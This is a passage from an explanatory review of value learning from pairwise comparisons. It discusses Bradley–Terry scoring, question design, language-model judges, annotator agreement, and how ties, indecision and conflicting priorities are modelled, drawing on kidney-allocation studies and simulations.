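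However, all 49 comparisons involve the chosen route. The paper gives the example of an agent that can choose a, b or c and always takes a. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would explain this behaviour, but so would scores of 3, 1 and 2, so we can't infer from it whether the agent prefers b or c.

This is a serious gap when learning what a value means, because the best option overall is often not the best on any single value. The fastest route may burn the most fuel and the most fuel-efficient may take an extra hour, so a traveller who cares about both may take a third route that comes second on each. To predict her choice, a model needs correct scores for the runners-up. Watching someone who drives purely for speed would reveal the fastest route but not how the slower ones compare.

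We can find the order of b and c by asking an agent to compare them, or we can infer it from graded labels. If an agent gives a label of 0.9 to a over b and 0.7 to a over c, the Bradley–Terry formula converts these into gaps of 2.20 and 0.85, which puts c ahead of b by 1.35. With ungraded labels, both answers would be 1 and the order of b and c would remain unknown.

### Which pairs to show

Indirect inference requires a chain of comparisons between the two entities. If passengers compare trains only with trains and buses only with buses, a model could add ten points to every train's score without changing any of its predictions for those pairs, so the answers would not show whether trains are more comfortable than buses. For this reason, when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact graded labels recover the scores, they require a chain between any two trajectories in the data.

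Connecting $n$ entities takes at least $n - 1$ comparisons. In the firefighter simulation, the researchers used 10,000 pairs per value from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, only about a thousand more than the minimum. They selected the pairs so that a chain of comparisons connected all the trajectories. If they had drawn pairs purely at random, about one trajectory in nine would not have appeared in any pair.

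One connected set of pairs is enough for all the values when they share rows. If each value has a separate set, each set must be connected on its own, because knowing how A and B compare on comfort does not connect them on sustainability. If the agents share a grounding and use the scale in the same way, a connected set can combine comparisons from several people. For example, Ana might compare A with B, and Ben might compare B with C.

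The pairs should also include bad options, because a model trained only on sensible routes learns little about how bad a terrible one is. In the single-agent simulations, the program that generated the trajectories took a random action 80% of the time, which produced plenty of poor behaviour. In the simulations of societies, most trajectories were good, but one in five came from a program that acted entirely at random.

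### Fixed data and fresh questions

A researcher can collect all the comparisons before training or continue collecting them during it. A fixed data set is easier to manage, because the agents only have to take part once and other researchers can reuse their answers. But a program's behaviour changes during training. It may find an odd route that its learned reward function wrongly scores very highly, and the fixed data may contain nothing similar.

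In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. One algorithm learned from fixed data, with 100 training comparisons per agent for each value and 100 for overall preference. The other started with fixed data but regularly paused to collect judgements from randomly chosen agents on trajectories from the program's own experience. In the first simulation, firefighters had two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the second, a car had to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads.

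In the table, *coherence* is how often the learned scores reproduce the agents' comparisons on a value, and *representativeness* is how often they reproduce the agents' overall preferences. Both are averages over agents, on comparisons that the researchers kept out of the fixed training data.

| Simulation and measure | Fixed data | With fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, coherence on professionalism | 0.860 | 0.967 |
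| Firefighters, coherence on proximity | 0.858 | 0.951 |
| Firefighters, representativeness | 0.915 | 0.968 |
| Car, coherence on achievement | 0.775 | 0.886 |
| Car, coherence on safety | 0.682 | 0.883 |
| Car, coherence on comfort | 0.628 | 0.748 |
| Car, representativeness | 0.771 | 0.908 |

The difference in behaviour was even larger. The researchers call the programs trained on fixed data incompetent in both simulations, while those trained with fresh questions came close to the best available trade-offs between the values.

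The second algorithm also required far more answers, so this result does not show that the timing of the questions made the difference. According to the paper's settings, the firefighter experiment had 400 rounds of questions, and in each round 11 of the 15 simulated agents labelled 300 pairs. That averages 88,000 pairs per agent, or 264,000 answers, since each pair needs two value labels and an overall label. A person taking five seconds per answer would need 367 hours. With fixed data, each agent supplied 300 training labels.

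Far fewer questions might be enough, since under the same settings the program stored at most 10,000 answered pairs at a time, about three rounds' worth, and trained on small samples of those. The researchers agree that real applications need fewer questions, but say theirs are easier than those of an earlier algorithm because each agent only reports its own preferences. The earlier algorithm asks for preferences under arbitrary weights, such as which trip a person would prefer if safety counted for 40% and comfort for 60%.

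### Language models as judges

None of these experiments required wording a question about a value, but wording matters when a person or a language model does the judging. For example, a passenger asked "which trip is more comfortable?" may name the trip she would rather take.

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare answers on a stated value. They split each value into several criteria. Kindness, for example, has eight, including "Prefer the response that considers impacts on all potentially affected parties". The judging model receives a scenario, usually a question from the forum r/AskReddit, and two answers from other models. It comments on each answer separately against the criteria, then chooses the first answer, the second or a tie. It can make these choices for all the criteria at once. The data resemble the shared rows above, without the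 column for overall preference. In the main experiment, eight models made around 30,000 comparisons per value over 1,000 scenarios.

Several features of this design help separate the value from overall liking. The judge does not know which model wrote which answer, so a model's reputation cannot sway it directly. The models that write the answers do not know the criteria, so they cannot tailor their answers to them. Splitting kindness into narrower criteria leaves less room for a vague impression. However, each criterion begins with "prefer", which people also use for overall liking. A more direct wording would be "Which response considers more of the affected parties?"

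Rewording the criteria had little effect on scores in the one test that Chang and colleagues report. Five language models each wrote their own criteria for conservatism, based on the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. The standard deviation of a model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points, while the scores of the eight models in the main experiment spanned 90 points. But all five versions had the same source, so the test is little evidence of what would happen if two people defined conservatism differently.

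Judges can also interpret the same written definition differently. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged kindness while playing 20 historical figures. The fitted differences between these judges ran roughly from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. One model played all the personas, so the result is not evidence of what the real people would have thought.

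The choice of scenarios also matters, because a pair of answers adds little information about a value if neither touches on it. When the value was deep ecology, a philosophy that holds that all living things have inherent worth, many comparisons ended in ties because few of the forum questions related to nature. These ties made the models' scores less certain.

The order of the two answers can also decide which one a language model prefers. Chang and colleagues tested five small models by showing them each pair in both orders, without allowing ties. Claude 3 Haiku picked whichever answer came second in 40% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever came first in 42%. Commenting on each answer separately before choosing reduced these figures to 26% and 24%. The researchers therefore collect every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of final judgements they need. All five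 models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the same check is easy to run on them.

### How closely people and models agree

Seven people, including some of the researchers, also judged kindness for Chang and colleagues. Each saw about 50 scenarios and answered on all eight criteria, giving around 400 labels per person. The researchers used each judge's labels to calculate how much that judge favoured each of the eight models, as shares that add up to 1. They measured the distance between the shares of any two judges, which can range from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate people about as closely as people approximate each other.

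The formula for the first figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average distance between two different people rises to 0.366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to each other. This may be partly due to noise, since each person's shares depend on only about 50 pairs of answers, and random error in both people's shares increases the distance between them. The comparison also covers only overall shares, so two judges could have similar shares while disagreeing on many individual pairs or on what a particular criterion means.

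Larger sets of human judgements exist for AI answers, but not all of them include comparisons on each attribute. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators rated answers on helpfulness and several other attributes. They rated the two answers to each prompt one after the other, to make the scores more consistent. The final data set contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Agreement on helpfulness reached a weighted kappa of 0.706, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure overstates how much the annotators agreed, because the researchers removed people who often disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five.

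Subtracting one rating from the other turns such data into a graded comparison for each attribute. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) did this with the overall scores in the same data set, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. Agreement on these preferences was 0.389, and it was 0.268 in another data set, where four people compared each pair directly and marked their preference as slight or significant. High agreement on ratings therefore does not guarantee high agreement on the differences between them, although part of the drop probably comes from the filtering used for the first figure.

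*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects comparisons from the start, on a six-option scale from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse. Three to five people judge each pair, and the researchers again keep the three judgements that agree most. Because "better" covers everything about the answer, these labels belong in the overall column and cannot show what any single value means.

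### When one judgement affects another

In psychology, the *halo effect* is the tendency of a good overall impression to raise someone's judgement of specific qualities. In value learning, a passenger who likes a trip because it is cheap may also call it comfortable, and the model of comfort would then partly describe price.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers some indirect evidence on whether irrelevant qualities influence judgements. Its annotators, who had been told to focus on substance, explained their overall preferences in writing. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattery, although earlier studies had found that both substantially influence judgements. The researchers take this as a sign that their instructions worked. They may be right, but people do not always know what influenced them, and an annotator who knows that style should not count has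 a reason not to mention it.

Labels for two values can be correlated even when neither judgement affected the other. In the Shanghai simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, faster roads also use less fuel, so efficiency and sustainability tend to rise together. The labels there are calculated from formulas, so no overall impression could have influenced them.

A better test would hold one value fixed and vary another. Researchers could show passengers two train trips with the same number of changes and the same interval between trains, but different prices. If passengers consistently call the cheaper trip more comfortable, price has affected their judgement of comfort. A second test would show two groups the same pairs, asking one group only about comfort and the other about overall preference and then comfort. Any systematic difference between the groups' comfort labels would come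 from the extra question. Chang and colleagues could run a similar test on their judges by asking about each criterion in a separate call, because when a model gives eight answers in one reply, the earlier ones may influence the later ones.

Shared rows put all the questions about a pair next to each other, where a halo effect is probably strongest. Separate sets allow different pairs for each question, so a passenger can judge the comfort of two trips without having to say which one she would take. But she then has to read more pairs, and nobody can check her value labels directly against her choice.

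## Indifference, conflict and unstable answers

When a passenger says that neither of two trips is more comfortable, the data set stores a label of 0.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as equal comfort. This is right if she thinks the trips are equally comfortable, but it may be wrong if she can't decide, knows too little about the trips, or doesn't see how comfort is relevant to them.

### What a tie can mean

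| State | Example | Can it arise when only one value is in question? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal merit | Two trips have the same changes and the same interval between trains | Yes |
| A difference too small to notice | One seat is a few millimetres wider | Yes |
| Conflict | One trip is an hour faster, and the other uses far less fuel | Only if the value has several parts |
| Incomparability | Neither of two careers is better, and they are not equally good either | Only if the value has several parts |
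| Lack of information | A driver has no idea how much fuel either road costs her | Yes |
| The value does not apply | A judge compares two pizza recipes on loyalty | Yes |

Conflict arises only when at least two considerations favour different options, so a question about travel time in minutes cannot produce it. A question about overall preference often can, since efficiency may favour one trip and sustainability the other. Asking about a single value removes that conflict, but many values have several parts, which can also conflict. In the rule for Swiss train journeys, comfort depends on the number of changes and the interval between trains, so a passenger may be torn between a direct train that runs once an hour and a trip with two changes that runs every ten minutes.

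Conflict is a state of the agent, while incomparability is a relation between the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls two options incomparable if neither seems to be at least as good as the other, and gives the example of studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher. A student may feel torn between two careers that she could rank after more thought, in which case she is conflicted even though the careers are comparable.

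Philosophers also call values *incommensurable* when they lack a common measure. Ruth Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers a "jumble" of ideas. Incommensurable values do not always lead to ties. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes James Griffin's notion of "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A driver who lets safety trump comfort has no exchange rate between the two but can still choose the safer car.

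### The small-improvement test

A student may be unable to say whether law or philosophy would be the better career for her. To check whether she considers them equal, a researcher can slightly raise the salary in law. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, so if the original was exactly as good as philosophy, the better-paid one must be better than philosophy. If she still cannot choose between the better-paid legal career and philosophy, she did not consider the original two equal.

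In a data set, this pattern consists of three answers: law ties with philosophy, improved law beats law, and improved law ties with philosophy. No scores can reproduce all three, because the two ties require law and improved law to have the same score, while the other answer requires improved law to score higher.

The test rules out equality but does not identify the cause of the tie. Differences that are too small to notice can produce the same pattern. Suppose a passenger notices only differences in travel time of five minutes or more. Trip A takes 60 minutes and trip B takes 57, so she calls them equal. If A is shortened to 54 minutes, she notices the improvement over the old A but still cannot tell the new A from B. Cutting ten minutes from one of two tied trips would always break the tie for her, so a tie that persists after much larger improvements suggests conflict or missing information.

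Philosophers disagree about what the test proves. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than". Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the test assumes transitivity. Someone who instead assumes that any two options are comparable can use the same answers to conclude that transitivity fails. This dispute matters less for learning values, because a weak order requires both comparability and transitivity, so it cannot fit the student's three answers whichever one fails.

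### Kidney choices with the option of a coin

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studied ties in a hypothetical choice between two patients who need the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and said who should receive the kidney. Their answers are therefore overall preferences, not judgements on a single value.

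In a pilot study with 15 such questions, 60 participants had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also choose to "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. In each question, one patient received more votes than the other. The table shows the share of all votes that went to these majority patients, under two common ways of handling the coin flips.

| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share for the majority patients |
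|---|---|
| Participants had to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

Neither treatment reproduced the forced-choice result, and both differences were statistically significant. If the two groups held similar views, and the coin only affected the answers of people who used it, the counts suggest that those people would have picked the majority's choice of patient roughly 71% of the time if forced to choose. Many of them probably leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on that preference.

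In one of the researchers' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most of those allowed to flip a coin instead did so. They evidently noticed the difference, so they may have thought that one drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney. A coin flip can express a view about fair procedure, and storing it as 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the participant saw no difference between the patients.

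A second study compared several explanations of the coin flips. Each participant made 40 choices between randomly generated patients. Of the 132 people who had the coin option and passed the attention checks, 106 flipped the coin at least once. The researchers fitted each model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. The first five models in the table differ in their rule for when a person flips the coin, and the other three are for comparison.

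| Model | People for whom it fitted best | Median fit on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flips if the patients have similar scores | 29 | −0.85 |
| Flips if both patients have high scores | 22 | −0.83 |
| Flips if the scores are very different | 11 | −0.90 |
| Flips if both patients have low scores | 8 | −0.88 |
| Flips unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 | −0.95 |
| Standard logit model | 5 | −0.90 |
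| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 |
| Random answers | 1 | −1.10 |

Fit here is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answers, so values closer to zero are better. Guessing evenly among the three responses gives −1.10. (The paper's text says that the ranking uses the training answers, but its table caption says unseen answers. Only the caption makes sense, since the neural network fitted the training answers almost perfectly and would otherwise have come first for nearly everyone.)

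No single explanation of ties fits everyone. The usual one, that people flip the coin when the two patients score similarly, worked best for 29 people. For 22 others, a better explanation was that they flipped it when both patients had a strong claim. The neural network ranked first for the most people, but its median fit was worse than guessing, probably because it memorised the few answers it was trained on.

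The fifth model, which was meant to capture conflict, was not the best fit for anyone. But it is a crude version of the idea. It counts a person as undecided whenever neither patient is better on everything, even if that person would gladly overlook one extra drink a week for the sake of two more dependents. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this model than against conflict as an explanation.

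### Answers that change

A person who is torn between two patients may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens by running up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, with no option to decline. Six of these choices were repeated in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

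*Stability* here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their more frequent choice, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and 86–88% for the three that divided the participants. Individual stability on the divisive pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair. In the first study, only one pair proved truly controversial, and its stability was 90%.

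Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants saw a window asking them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, for example, they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1.

Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler's team estimated how much each participant cared about each feature and used these weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, answers tended to be less stable when the two scores were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54). Patients could have similar scores even if they differed on all five features. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain five more years of life, had one more dependent and had a healthier weight, while the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours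 a week. Another pair also differed on all five features, but nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and stability was 99%.

These findings are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a small gap between scores makes the choice nearly random. They are equally consistent with conflict between strong considerations. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because participants had no way to say they were undecided.

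Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so more than half of the disagreement within a person may come from training on so few answers. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore may not mean that people change almost as much from day to day as they differ from each other.

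In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the United States to explain such choices aloud. In one pair, taken from the earlier study, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had one dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Twelve participants chose A. One person who felt indecisive decided by years of life, while another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list. These two rules led to opposite choices. A third chose A but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

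Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview, for example about whether dependents should count, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Several wanted to know more about the patients. Missing information can make a person's answers inconsistent even if their values stay the same, because they may assume something different each time.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, later searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, including hedging, self-correction and remarks that a choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs in at least two of the three choices. Their criteria include phrases such as "I think maybe", which people also use out of politeness or habit, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many people were torn.

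### A model that keeps both sides of the evidence

A weighted sum adds up the considerations for and against an option and keeps only the total. Flanigan and Si propose a model that records the evidence for each option separately. The model applies to *decision rules*, which specify a choice for every possible case, such as every pair of patients. A person has several *priorities*, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting her family. Each priority is a weak order, like each value in a grounding, but it ranks whole rules instead of single options. The priorities have weights that add up to 1.

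In a single case, let $\delta_j$ be the amount, from −1 to 1, by which priority $j$ favours the first option over the second, and let $\omega_j$ be the priority's weight. The evidence for the two options is

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0)$$

The person's state depends on the total evidence, $r = s^+ + s^-$, and on the difference, $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$. If $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$, she is indifferent, because nothing she cares about is much at stake. If $r$ reaches this threshold but $|\kappa|$ is smaller than $\tau_\kappa r$, she is in conflict, because both sides have substantial evidence and neither clearly outweighs the other. Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

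The table applies this to four invented pairs of trips. Efficiency and sustainability have equal weight, and both thresholds are 0.25. The last column gives the chance of choosing trip 1 under the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of $10\kappa$. Flanigan and Si use the same multiplier in their simulations.

| Trip 1's lead on efficiency | Trip 1's lead on sustainability | Evidence for trip 1 | Evidence for trip 2 | State | Bradley–Terry |
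|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Conflict | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | Indifference | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Prefers trip 1 | 0.97 |

The Bradley–Terry model treats the first two pairs as identical, although the traveller would hardly care about one choice and might agonise over the other. All the evidence in the third pair favours trip 1, but there is too little of it for a firm preference. The choice between the patients who have three and four drinks a week may be similar, since people picked one under pressure but flipped a coin when allowed to.

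If efficiency were the traveller's only priority, all the evidence would favour one option, so there could be no conflict. To represent someone torn about comfort alone, a researcher would have to enter the parts of comfort as separate priorities.

Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict as a mixture of two of McElfresh's explanations, that the options have similar scores and that both are strong. Those explanations fit best for 51 of the 106 people who used the coin. This is encouraging but indirect support for their notion, because McElfresh's models compare overall scores and do not trace indecision to competing priorities.

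### Where the Bradley–Terry model fits in

If both thresholds are zero, any evidence is enough to avoid indifference and any difference is enough to avoid conflict, so the person always leans one way. Her answers then depend only on $\kappa$ and random noise. A further condition is that the priorities are *perfectly separable*, Flanigan and Si's term for when each priority favours an option by the same amount whatever the rule does in other cases. With such priorities, $\kappa$ is the difference between two scores, one for each option.

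Flanigan and Si prove that these two restrictions yield exactly the models in which people compare two scores with some noise, such as the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Given any scoring function, they construct a single priority that adds up the scores over all cases. Given any set of separable priorities, they construct a scoring function by taking the weighted sum of the priorities. Both constructions preserve the best decision rule.

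The theorem shows what the Bradley–Terry model leaves out, but not how often people violate its assumptions. A good fit to forced answers would not settle this either, because someone who is often in conflict but resolves it according to the evidence, with the usual noise, gives the same forced answers as someone who is never in conflict.

### Priorities that no single comparison can express

Some priorities are not separable. Suppose a charity has two food parcels, and each can go to a volunteer's cousin or to a stranger. The volunteer wants both people to get something. If a researcher asks her only about the first parcel, her answer should depend on who gets the second. She should choose the stranger if the cousin gets the second parcel, and the cousin if the stranger gets it. If she weighs both possibilities equally, her wish for both people to get something gives her no reason to choose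 either person.

Flanigan and Si prove that a priority like this does not affect forced answers. Across all possible rules for the other cases, half of the leads are $+\delta$ and half are $-\delta$. Swapping the two options produces the same set of numbers, so the priority cancels out of $\kappa$. No number of single-case comparisons can reveal the priority or its weight. Graded labels would not help either if the grades depend on $\kappa$.

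The consequences can be severe. Suppose the volunteer puts 90% of her weight on equality and 10% on helping family. The table shows how well each plan does by her own standards.

| Plan | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to the cousin | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both parcels to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her answers about single parcels reflect only the family priority. An algorithm that fits these answers perfectly will give both parcels to the cousin, which she would consider almost as bad as the worst plan.

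Sometimes the comparisons still partly reflect a volunteer's priority, but standard methods draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose another volunteer wants the cousin to receive 55% of the parcels over time and the stranger 45%. If the stranger gets the second parcel, giving the first to the cousin improves the balance by 0.6 on Flanigan and Si's measure. If the cousin gets the second parcel, giving the first to the stranger improves it by 0.4. On average, the comparisons slightly favour giving each parcel to the cousin. A Bradley–Terry learner therefore infers that the cousin should get every parcel, although the volunteer wanted a nearly even split.

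These results assume that people consider every possible rule for the other cases and treat them all alike. In practice, a volunteer might know that the stranger received last week's parcel and answer accordingly. A researcher could state such facts in the question, or ask the volunteer to compare complete two-week plans. The choice of entities therefore matters for values such as fairness, because a worker can hardly say whether one shift is fairer than another but can compare two monthly rotas.

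### The simulated cost of forced answers

To estimate how much forced answers distort what an algorithm learns, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features. All the priorities were separable, which ruled out the problem from the food parcels. They drew 40 sets of weights at random and set both thresholds to 0.25. The algorithm assumed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were indifferent or in conflict. In the table, an average loss of 100% would mean always choosing the worst of the five available candidates. The worst-case figures give the loss on the single most unfavourable choice.

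| How people settled undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average losses were small, so forced answers may be good enough for a system that only has to make sensible choices most of the time. The estimated weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14–24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the algorithm overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. When they favoured people like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own features in 35 runs. These errors matter more in value learning, where the weights are meant to describe what a person cares about.

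The researchers invented these ways of settling a hard choice, but two of them resemble what Keswani's participants described. Several said they decided difficult cases by a single prominent feature. Some also worried about their own bias, for example that being a parent made them value a patient's dependents more. How often and how strongly real people do either is unknown, so the percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any actual survey.

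### Letting people report indecision

A survey could avoid these distortions by adding an option such as "I can't decide". That answer can also be informative. In the second pair of trips above, the leads are 0.8 and −0.8. If the traveller has to choose and picks trip 1, her weight on efficiency must be above 0.5. If she can report conflict and does so, the weight must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. If she has that option but still picks trip 1, the weight is at least 0.625. Ignoring noise, each of the three possible answers narrows the range more than a forced choice does.

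In further simulations, an algorithm chose each question to be as informative as possible. The next table shows the results with both thresholds set to 0.4. The largest possible error in the weights is 2.

| What people could answer | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Indecision allowed, but the algorithm discards it | 0.34 | 1.8% |
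| Indecision allowed and used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

When the model used undecided answers, the error fell below 0.05 after roughly 25 questions, while forced choices still had a higher error after four times as many. The forced choices in this comparison were free of the distortions described earlier, so the advantage comes from the extra information in undecided answers. Discarding those answers was the worst policy because it removes a biased selection of cases.

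The algorithm did almost as well when people used a single option for both indifference and conflict. It could also learn the thresholds along with the weights, rather than needing them in advance. Distinguishing indifference from conflict may still be useful. Flanigan and Si suggest that indifference shows where a group has room to compromise, while conflict marks the morally difficult cases.

All of these savings come from simulated people, who are unusually reliable respondents. In the model, noise affects choices and reports of conflict, but a person reports indifference exactly when $r$ is below the threshold. Whether or not a person reports indifference, the answer therefore gives the algorithm exact information about the weights. Real people might choose "I can't decide" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, or because they think a lottery is fair, as in the kidney studies.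 Flanigan and Si also expect smaller gains if the questions are random. At the most extreme thresholds, where undecided answers were very common, forced choices did better, but only on the implausible assumption that people resolve all their indecision without bias.

### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose *priority-aware learning* as a remedy. A person first describes in her own words how a decision rule should and should not behave, and the researcher translates each statement into a formula. The person then compares options and explains her choices. If she mentions a new priority while explaining, the algorithm adds it to the list and reinterprets her earlier answers. Once the formulas are fixed, every answer, including "I can't decide", puts a simple limit on the possible weights.

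This would correct the mistake about the volunteer who wants a 55% share for her cousin. An algorithm that accounts for her concern with shares could interpret her answers as a slight preference for her cousin, whereas a standard one infers that the cousin should get everything. It would not be enough for the volunteer who wants equality. She could put equality on the list, but comparisons of single parcels would still not show how much weight she gives it, so the researcher would need another type of question, such as a comparison of whole plans.

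Translating words into formulas is also difficult. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should do so in as many cases as it can, or that a rule is unacceptable if it ever fails to. The person may not know which she means. Flanigan and Si suggest that the algorithm should remain uncertain between such readings and ask her again when the difference affects a decision. They have not tested this procedure in simulation or with people.

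The kidney interviews offer some support for this division of work. Participants could usually explain which features mattered to them and why, and many said they weighed the features against each other, but they could not give precise weights. People's explanations may therefore be a good source for the list of priorities, and their comparisons a good source for the weights. However, the participants who changed their minds often did so while giving their reasons, so asking people to explain their choices may change the priorities the algorithm is meant to learn.

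## How ties are coded, modelled and scored

A researcher has to decide how the training algorithm handles a tie, whatever the passenger meant by it. The usual choices are to discard the tie, store it as a label of 0.5, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. The researcher also has to decide how to count ties when measuring how well the trained model reproduces people's answers.

### Discarding ties

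Discarding ties is simple, but it can waste many judgements. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) analysed 1,374,996 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of these comparisons, so discarding them would remove about 280,000 judgements.

Dropping ties can also make a mild preference look overwhelming. Suppose ten passengers compare two trips on comfort, and five prefer trip A while five call it a tie. Without the ties, every answer favours A, so widening the gap between the trips' estimated values always improves the Bradley–Terry model's fit. If the researcher instead codes each preference for A as 1 and each tie as 0.5, the average label is 0.75 and the estimated gap is 1.10.

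Leaving a pair out also removes any constraint on its scores. In the Swiss train data, the rule for comfort used two features, changes and the interval between trains, and could not rank the 28% of pairs in which only one of them favoured a trip. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not treat these pairs as ties, but left their comfort scores unconstrained. When they fitted a single value system to all 388 passengers, it put 99% of its weight on comfort. They suspect that the unconstrained pairs made this possible. If so, the comfort scores partly reflect which trips people chose, whatever the reason.

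### Coding a tie as 0.5

A label of 0.5 does constrain the scores. If $d = A(e) - A(e')$ is the gap between them, the cross-entropy loss for a tie and its slope are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{d}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Its slope is positive when the first entity's score is higher and negative when it is lower, so training always pushes the scores together. This is correct for the computed labels in the 2026 paper on single agents, where a label is 0.5 only if the true scores are equal.

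Coding a tie as 0.5 treats the two options as equally good, which is wrong if the agent only means that the difference is small. For example, suppose a passenger notices differences in travel time only when they are five minutes or more. If she is shown ten trips, each three minutes longer than the one before, she calls every neighbouring pair a tie. If the researcher asks only about neighbouring pairs and codes her answers as 0.5, the best-fitting model gives all ten trips the same score, although the first is 27 minutes faster than the last.

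With a *tie band*, each answer would mean only that the difference is below some limit. Nine gaps of less than five minutes can add up to anything below 45 minutes, so the true total of 27 is allowed. But the band does not show which end of the chain is faster. To find out, the researcher would have to ask about trips that are further apart.

### Giving ties their own probability

The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is a probabilistic version of the tie band. One can derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that a judge perceives the gap $d$ plus logistic noise and picks the first entity whenever this perceived gap is positive. The Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold $\eta$. The judge picks the first entity if the perceived gap is above $\eta$, picks the second if it is below $-\eta$, and otherwise reports a tie.

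The formulas are shorter in terms of *strengths*, which are the exponentials of the scores. With $\pi = e^{A(e)}$, $\pi' = e^{A(e')}$ and $\kappa = e^{\eta}$, the chances that the judge picks the first or the second entity are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - \eta)}} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \kappa\pi'}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{\pi'}{\kappa\pi + \pi'}$$

Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance of a tie:

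$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\kappa^2 - 1)\,\pi\pi'}{(\pi + \kappa\pi')(\kappa\pi + \pi')}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

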